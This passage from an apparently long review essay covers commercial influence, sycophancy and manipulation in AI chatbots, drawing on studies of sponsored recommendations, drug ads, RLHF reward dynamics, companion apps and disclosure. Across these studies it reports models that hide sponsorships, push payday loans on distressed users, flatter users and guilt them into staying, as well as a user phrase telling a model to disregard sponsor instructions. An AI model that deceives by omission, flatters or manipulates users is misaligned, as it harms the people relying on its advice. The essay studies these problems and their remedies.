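In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, times or stopovers, but the models misled users by omission. An average of 21% of the answers that mentioned a sponsored flight left out its price, and 65% did not reveal the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus never left out the price but almost never revealed the sponsorship.

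The most worrying result concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A user with serious money problems wanted advice, and the prompt told the model to promote certain lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the lenders in at most 1% of trials. Every other model tested recommended them in more than 60% of trials, even though the instruction didn't require it when a loan wouldn't help the user.

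Wu and colleagues' results are best read as showing that a suggestion from the company deploying a model can be enough to make it favour advertisers. They don't show that models do this without being asked. One objection is that a model which follows the company's instructions is doing its job, just as we don't usually accuse a shop employee of betrayal for mentioning the house brand when told to. Wu and colleagues reply that their prompt made a suggestion and left the model to decide, though they hold the websites responsible as well as the developers.

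Telling a model to put customers first doesn't always work. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often above 90% of the time. A company that gave its assistant this instruction in good faith could increase sponsored recommendations without knowing it, unless it tested the result.

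Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the problem may have changed. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user could remove the models' preference for sponsored products, though harmful products remained a concern.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) studies a less obvious way to steer people, through the question an assistant asks before recommending anything. Suppose the sponsor's headphones are more comfortable, a rival's have a longer battery life, and their microphones are equally good. A fair assistant would ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A biased one could ask whether comfort or the microphone matters more. A user who cares most about battery life and then about comfort would truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant would recommend the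 sponsor's pair. In Li's test of GPT-6 Sol, a mild instruction had no effect.

In Li's simulation, one model asked the question and a separate recommender, which was not told about the sponsorship, chose the product. When Li told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from one product, no choices changed. When Li told it to leave out the rival's main strength, sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. This made the simulated user worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. An AI judge reviewed 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, so an auditor who checked only for that consistency would have passed the assistant. The users and products were artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about real shoppers.

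### Advertisements that the model reads

A model can also favour a sponsor without being told to. AI agents increasingly shop on websites for their users, and advertising there can influence them much as it influences people. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested such agents in a simulated shop. When the shop had no promotions, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, bought the best product for the user every time. It did so only 63.3% of the time when the shop put its preferred products in slots labelled as sponsored near the top of the results. Moving a worse product into one of these slots raised the number of times the model bought it from 0 to 48 out of 60.

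*Ad-verse Effects*, a study by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested whether drug advertisements sway the treatments that AI models recommend. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the study gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Each model received the cases both alone and preceded by a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the figure rose from 0% to 100%.

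Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, propose a definition of commercial influence that fits this experiment exactly:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the intervention − chance without it

By this measure, the ads' influence was 12.6 points, which means about a quarter of the recommendations for the advertised drug would not have happened without the ad. Nobody could tell from the answers which recommendations these were.

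The size of the effect varied widely between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French summary of the study, reports effects of more than 20 points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. The researchers used versions from February 2026. Some models already resisted this kind of influence, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

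The ads mostly changed which of several reasonable treatments the models chose, and did not clearly push them towards unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. That limits the harm, but it also means a doctor checking the advice would find nothing wrong with it. Suitable drugs can still differ in ways that matter to a patient, such as price, and the study did not examine costs or health outcomes. In a subset of free-text answers, the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time, although they often repeated its claims.

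This was also a simulation, with the ad placed directly in the model's input. It shows what could happen if a chatbot's model can read the advertising around a conversation. A company could avoid the problem by keeping that advertising out of the model's input.

### What the chatbot companies do and promise

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertising in ChatGPT, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called advertising a last resort. The financial reason is fairly clear. Xu and colleagues report more than 900 million weekly users but just over 50 million paying subscribers, or about one user in eighteen.

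Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

| Service | Advertising | What the company states |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Below answers, for eligible users of the free and cheapest paid plans | Ads have clear labels, are separate from answers and do not influence them |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Below answers, chosen using the whole conversation | A separate "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation |
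| AI Overviews (Google's summaries in search) | Above, below and in some markets within the summary | Ads come from Google's existing search and shopping campaigns |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in answers | Conversations may help to personalise ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings with direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
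| Claude (Anthropic) | None | No ads beside conversations, and no influence by advertisers on answers |

None of these companies has disclosed selling influence over the wording of an answer. Their ads look more like a search engine's separate ad slots than like the persuasive bookseller in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. In that experiment, simply putting sponsored books first had little effect. If the companies keep to their stated policies, the largest effects reported here describe what chatbots could do rather than what these companies' chatbots do now. Smaller shops and travel sites that build assistants on the same models have made no such promises and can write whatever instructions they like.

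A user has no good way to check these promises. She can see the ad under the answer, but not whether the model read the ad before answering, or whether the company told the model to be a little less enthusiastic about an advertiser's rivals. Qiu and Mei point out that academic research and the companies' advertising systems both focus on product mentions, the most visible kind of influence. They worry more about influence over how an answer frames a subject, what the user does next and what she comes to want over time.

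Xu and colleagues propose a design that would make a promise of separation easier to keep. The model writes its answer without any advertising, and separate software then inserts labelled ads between passages. Advertisers write the ads in advance, so the company can check each one before anyone reads it. They bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, so they never see the conversation. Users might still dislike the ads. In a small 2025 survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% found ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% found them acceptable.

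*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses a provider that sells both subscriptions and advertising, and so must set its prices, service quality and amount of advertising together. A better model identifies the user's needs more accurately, which improves the answer and also makes it easier to match her with an ad. If a regulator capped the amount of advertising, the provider could raise the subscription price or offer a worse free service, so users might gain less from the cap than they expected.

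## Warmth and agreement as sources of trust

Sycophancy can make an assistant's objective differ from its user's even if the assistant has no sponsor. The user wants an accurate answer, but training on people's ratings rewards answers that people like. These goals conflict whenever the truth is unwelcome, so the model may learn to agree with the user even when she is wrong.

### How ratings come to reward agreement

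Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow the process from the ratings to the finished model. People compare pairs of answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then build a reward model, a program that predicts these choices by giving each answer a score. In the most common version,

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

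Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an idealised form, it multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

For example, a user might write that she thinks antibiotics will clear up her cold, which they won't. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that corrects her. The agreeing answer then scores 0.41 higher, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β. When β is large, this mild preference among raters can make the model agree almost every time. If the model agreed with her 20% of the time before training, it will agree 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10.

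The effect is much weaker if the model rarely agreed with her before training. A model that agreed only once in 1,000 times will still agree less than 1% of the time after training when β is 5. Raters can also prevent the problem without being unanimous. If almost all of them reject a few of the agreeing answers, the average score for agreement can fall below the score for correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They wrote questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, then used the models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, increasing the number of candidates raised sycophancy on those questions and lowered it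 on the rest. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the second problem is worst when users rate answers to their own messages, as they do with a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

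A machine that agrees with its user seems helpful to her because she usually asks about things she can't judge herself. If she is right 70% of the time and the machine always agrees with her, it is also right 70% of the time, but it will seem right every time until events prove otherwise. Its agreement makes her more confident but no more accurate. A friendly tone may also persuade her that it means well, which is part of what Lee and See call purpose. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it is competent.

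Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. But developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a model only implies it. The model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

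### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

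The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

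This is the company's own account, and it contains no measurements of how much each change contributed. But it shows why user approval is a poor test for sycophancy. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the model, and a sycophantic model does well on that measure. The company noticed the problem within days, though a milder change might have gone unnoticed for much longer. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch.

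### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy can raise trust while harming judgement, because it measured both. The study began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the writer in every case, but 11 AI models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

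The researchers then asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. Another 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

In the live conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Their trust in the chatbot's performance was about 8% higher and in its morals about 9% higher, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. Among people who wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

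For the imagined disputes, higher trust clearly went with worse judgement, at least by the forum's standards. The live conversations are harder to interpret because nobody established who had been at fault. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some people may therefore have been criticised unfairly, and part of the difference in trust may only show that people dislike being condemned. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

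*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that extra flattery doesn't always increase trust. It compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average scores, 4.26 for trust and 4.41 for satisfaction. The objective version scored 3.73 and 3.76. A developer who wanted high ratings would have little reason to make the ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, but good reason not to make it more objective.

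Users had trouble recognising sycophancy in Cheng's experiments. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Participants who believed that an AI system had written the advice trusted it less than those who believed that a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

The harm may extend to other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main result in its title. In one of its experiments, people talked to an assigned AI system every other day for three weeks.

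### Models with a warmer style

Cheng and colleagues also rewrote some of the advice in the style of a close friend, keeping its content the same. Whether the advice agreed with people affected their judgement, but the warmer style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Training a model to sound warmer can change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to be more empathetic and informal, while trying to preserve their content. They trained five models on these answers, then asked the original and warm versions questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

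The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when she mentioned feeling sad. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise answers to the same messages. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training procedure itself probably didn't cause the warm models' extra errors.

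Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. The test questions are unlike a message from a sad user with a mistaken belief about her illness, and she may be less inclined to question a sympathetic answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors and found that warmth can make advice worse. They did not measure whether people trusted the warm versions more or acted on their mistakes.

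### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the appeal of a warm chatbot lasts. The researchers made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from one that was formal and impersonal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks.

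People found the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the impersonal ones on a 100-point scale, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Meanwhile, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, scored 2.7 points higher on a measure of reliance and were 5.8 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. These versions improved mood slightly straight after conversations, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after a month.

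In Kirk and colleagues' study, reliance rose without clear benefit or harm to users, apart from the time they spent. The researchers measured attachment and reliance, which differ from trust. But the results show that ratings from a single conversation, which developers often use in training, overstate how much people will like such a model later.

Other evidence of harm from long use is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the version of a chatbot people received had no significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

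### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps provide AI characters for friendship, romance or support, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 short conversations on six popular apps, and each conversation ended with a goodbye.

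Five of the apps replied with emotional manipulation in 37.4% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They used guilt, pleading and hints about something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support well-being, never did this. The audit can't show whether the other companies intended the behaviour or whether their models picked it up in training. But the result for Flourish suggests that a companion app doesn't need to manipulate its users.

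In one experiment, 1,161 people each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or continue. A separate group of 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
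| Hint that there is one more thing to tell her | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing her arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that she is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies mostly made them angry enough to respond. They did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Many were also polite to the chatbot. In a sample of those who continued, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

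De Freitas and colleagues measured continued use and the intention to quit, but not trust in the chatbot's advice. The harm in the experiment was also small, less than a minute and a half of extra time. Still, the experiment shows that a provider can't treat longer conversations as proof that users are better off. The replies with pleading or a grabbed arm would probably drive customers away. The hint kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. A company that tested all six replies for profit would probably choose the hint.

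### The case for warmth

People may ignore accurate advice from an adviser they find cold. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which people found humanlike AI agents more trustworthy and complied with more of their requests. They also cite their own earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness because people felt heard.

A warm adviser that is less accurate than a blunt one can help a user just as much if she follows more of its advice. Suppose she is right 70% of the time by herself and a blunt adviser is right 90% of the time. A warm adviser is right 82.6% of the time, a drop of 7.4 points, which is the average loss Ibrahim and colleagues found. If she follows a random half of the blunt adviser's advice, she will be right 80% of the time. To do as well with the warm adviser, she would have to follow 79% of its advice. That is possible for someone who strongly dislikes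 bluntness, but in Kirk's experiment a relationship-seeking style raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100, which doesn't suggest such a large effect.

The trade-off may be avoidable. Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of advice without changing its content, so a chatbot can tell someone kindly that she is wrong. Ibrahim's results show that developers can't assume a warm model will do this, so they need to test it on users who are upset and mistaken, as well as on exam questions.

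Some people also want validation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users valued its affirming replies as emotional support and compared them to psychotherapy. Others were annoyed and no longer trusted its judgement. If a user has had a terrible day and wants comfort, a comforting reply serves her objective. But if she asks whether to send an angry resignation letter, a reply that calls it a brave decision in order to please her no longer does.

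### Newer models

These studies give limited evidence of how sycophantic the latest models are. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, and Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024. Developers have since released many successors. Between 2023 and 2025, newer models tended to be warmer. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released in that period on how much they acted as if seeking a relationship with the user, and the average rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored not far below the moderate level at which people in their experiment became most attached.

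*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) still finds the problem in ordinary chatbots. People in the study tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help. The rule was that the numbers were even, but people tended to start with a narrower guess. An unmodified GPT chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to give examples that confirmed the user's guess. Of the people using the unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples of even numbers.

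## Disclosure, warnings and safeguards that do not rely on trust

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the adviser disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest included disclosure. Disclosure costs little, and advisers like it because they can carry on much as before.

A disclosure protects a user only if she works out how much the disclosed interest has affected the advice and corrects for it. A traveller who sees "Sponsored" beside a hotel knows that somebody paid, but not whether the hotel is £2 or £40 worse for her than the next one. Disclosure can also cause harm of its own, as it did in several experiments.

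### What advisers do after disclosing

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased, and that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict. The experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes in detail, paired 147 students as advisers and estimators to judge the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then made their own estimate.

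Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more the further the estimate exceeded the true value. For half of these conflicted advisers, a line in large bold type under their suggestion disclosed how they were paid. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average result | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
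| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the suggestions by $4.00 but widened the gap between suggestion and estimate by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance. As a result, estimators made larger errors. They earned less too, though the fall in pay was just short of statistical significance.

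The average estimate after disclosure was nonetheless almost exactly right. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to move an estimate closer to the true value. Errors on individual jars still grew, because the advice was more inflated and the estimates were more scattered. Disclosure also increased errors when Cain measured them against what unbiased advisers had thought the jars were worth.

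A second experiment removed the oddity by using houses near the university, whose prices people could judge fairly well. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers who disclosed suggested an average of $255,394, compared with $236,137 for those who did not and about $204,500 for advisers with no conflict. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. This time, recipients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) conclude in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that disclosure backfires when recipients discount too little to make up for the worse advice.

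Cain gives two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is strategic, as advisers expect the listener to discount what they tell her and exaggerate to compensate. The second is moral licensing, in which people feel entitled to behave worse because they have already done something decent. Once advisers have warned the listener, misleading her seems fairer to them.

The strategic reason applies quite well to a language model, though the model presumably doesn't need to ease its conscience. If a company trains an assistant to maximise sales and then adds a label that lowers them, training will favour whatever wording restores them. The staff who write the assistant's instructions can also feel that the label gives them licence to bias its advice. Nobody has yet tested either effect in a commercial chatbot.

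Listeners find it hard to ignore a figure they have seen. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

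### Pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. In the first experiment in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain), 120 pairs of strangers met at a research truck in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair chose between two lotteries, and the other gave advice. In a pilot test, 98% of people had preferred lottery A, but most advisers would get a prize draw of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B. The chooser could see all the prizes, so she had all the information she needed to decide well.

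When advisers did not disclose their conflict of interest, 42% of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76% when advisers disclosed it. Choosers who received a disclosure along with a recommendation of the worse lottery trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. The researchers call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar, because choosers heard the disclosure as a request for a favour.

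Disclosure still led more people to choose the worse lottery when the top prize was $50 instead of $20, raising the share from 30% to 75%. Advisers' recommendations did not become significantly more biased in these experiments, so the harm came from the pressure on the chooser.

In later experiments in the series, several changes reduced that pressure. When the adviser revealed the conflict in person, 77% of choosers took the worse lottery. The share fell to 60% when the researchers revealed it instead, and to 43% when the chooser also knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure. Privacy also reduced the pressure. Of the choosers who decided in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, 71% took the worse lottery at first, but only 41% kept that choice once the adviser had left and they could change their minds.

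In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe a related worry that turning down advice after a conflict of interest is disclosed will look like an accusation of bias. People had this worry whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and whether the conflict was large or small, but it too diminished when an outside source made the disclosure.

It is unclear how much of this applies to machines. Few people would feel guilty about depriving a booking site of its commission. But many users of companion apps politely explain themselves to the chatbot before leaving, and a provider could give its assistant a persona that seems hurt by a refusal. A cautious designer would present the disclosure separately from what the assistant says and let the user decide later.

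Disclosing a conflict of interest can raise trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded by the blogger. The effect weakened when readers took time to think about what the disclosure meant.

### Disclosure when the advice is good

An adviser with a conflict of interest often gives good advice anyway, and a warning can make people reject it. In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) tested several policies by giving laypeople a decision task with different kinds of adviser. Disclosures could hurt people when the conflicted adviser's advice was not biased, which was true in most cases. They were more useful when the adviser knew little more than the layperson, and harmful when the adviser knew much more.

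In the earlier example, the adviser's objective conflicts with the user's in 30% of decisions. If every recommendation carries the same label, the label doesn't help her tell which decisions those are. She can either discount every recommendation, and lose good advice, or discount none.

Evidence on disclosure is mixed in medicine, where several laws require drug companies' payments to doctors to be disclosed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises a study by Rose and colleagues in which disclosure made patients more aware of such payments but did not change their stated trust or how likely they were to attend an appointment. A Massachusetts disclosure law did reduce prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. After a 2012 federal law, average payments hardly changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors.

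The Massachusetts result suggests that disclosure may work because advisers fear for their reputations, even if patients ignore the disclosures. That would require someone else, such as a journalist or an employer, to read them.

### Live commentary on a manipulative chatbot

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result on warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They built an interface, DISARM, that comments on a chatbot's tactics during the conversation, and tested it on 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

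Participants first rated how true various statements were, from 0 to 100, and picked a topic from those they were unsure about. They then sent the chatbot between seven and ten messages and rated the statement again. Half of them used an ordinary chat window.

For the other half, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. After that, a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be working on the reader and what hidden incentive it might serve. A summary showed a running count for the whole conversation.

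People without the commentary moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with the commentary also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions, at 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02. The commentary lowered ratings of the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations and of its capability by 0.52. So people mostly seem to have concluded, correctly, that the chatbot's motives were worse than its skill.

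The effect is surprisingly large compared with the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which more than half of readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. But unlike a label, the commentary pointed out the persuasive phrase as the user read it, and named the tactic and the goal, so she didn't have to guess how the interest had affected the advice. It also came from the interface around the chatbot rather than the chatbot itself, an arrangement that reduced pressure in Sah's lottery experiments.

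People could benefit from the chatbot without arguing with it. They continued the conversation without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who went along with it more often also changed their beliefs more, though this may only be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. DISARM's commentary was about as clear as a warning can be. It could also have signalled to participants which answers the researchers wanted.

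The chatbot also received no training or instructions to overcome the commentary, whereas the human advisers in the coin experiment knew about the disclosure and exaggerated to compensate. Smith and colleagues did not test the commentary with an honest chatbot, so we can't tell whether the commentary helps people distinguish good advice from bad or just makes them resist all advice.

By the end of the study, after everyone had learned what the chatbot was doing, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind weakened more among people who had seen the commentary. This loss of trust may be a reasonable response to a manipulative chatbot, but it could also lead people to ignore an assistant that deserves their trust.

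### Who would supply the commentary

DISARM could identify the chatbot's tactics because the researchers made the chatbot write a plan before each reply. The interface displayed this plan, which included the tactic and incentive the chatbot would use, if any. An outsider would have only the text of the conversation.

Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulation without the plan and failed. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelling the same replies barely agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. Better models may agree more closely with human labels, but the two researchers' scores suggest that people often disagree about what counts as manipulation.

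The provider is therefore best placed to supply the commentary but has the least reason to do so. A company willing to warn users about each manipulative sentence could more easily delete the sentence. Smith and colleagues suggest something similar, using the chatbot's plan to stop a manipulative reply before the user sees it.

A regulator could require companies to keep such plans and hand them over. That would help when somebody has instructed a model to pursue a sponsor's interests, because the instruction exists in writing. It would help less when the bias comes from training, as sycophancy does, since there may be no plan to hand over.

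### Asking for a comparison table

A user can sometimes block a sponsor's influence without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to the user's message in Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiment, where the sponsored ticket cost about twice as much as an otherwise similar one. The tests covered ten open models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models.

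| What the user added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

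The table request cut the rate to 1% or less in eleven of the twelve models, and to 8% in the twelfth. It also worked better than an instruction from the company. Telling GPT-4o in its standing instructions to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table cut it to zero.

The request probably works because it replaces a vague judgment, which an instruction to "favour the sponsor" can sway, with a rule that leaves no room for favour. Asking the model to play an independent adviser leaves the judgment vague, and two of the models behaved almost exactly as before.

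This makes the method less general than the figures suggest. The flights differed mainly in price, so "the cheapest acceptable one" was the right answer. Someone choosing a hotel or a pension may not be able to state a rule that captures what she wants. The model was also given both flights. An assistant that searches for the options itself could produce a neutral table that omits the best hotel.

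*Just Ask for a Table* argues that the four requests would not help when the product is harmful, because a person in distress is in no position to shop around, but it did not try them on such conversations. When a user in financial trouble asked for help and the company's instructions promoted payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or payday loans in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These figures come from a keyword count that included any warnings against the lenders, but the researchers read 30 replies and estimated the resulting overcount at below 2%. The user needs an adviser that questions whether she should borrow at all, which a neutral table of payday lenders would not do, and she may not know to ask for one.

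Relying on users to protect themselves is also a problem, even when they know how. Hila (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that each person can sensibly decide that checking an AI system isn't worth the effort, and that together these decisions lower the standard of checking for everybody. He proposes institutional norms that commit people to checking.

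### A second adviser with no stake

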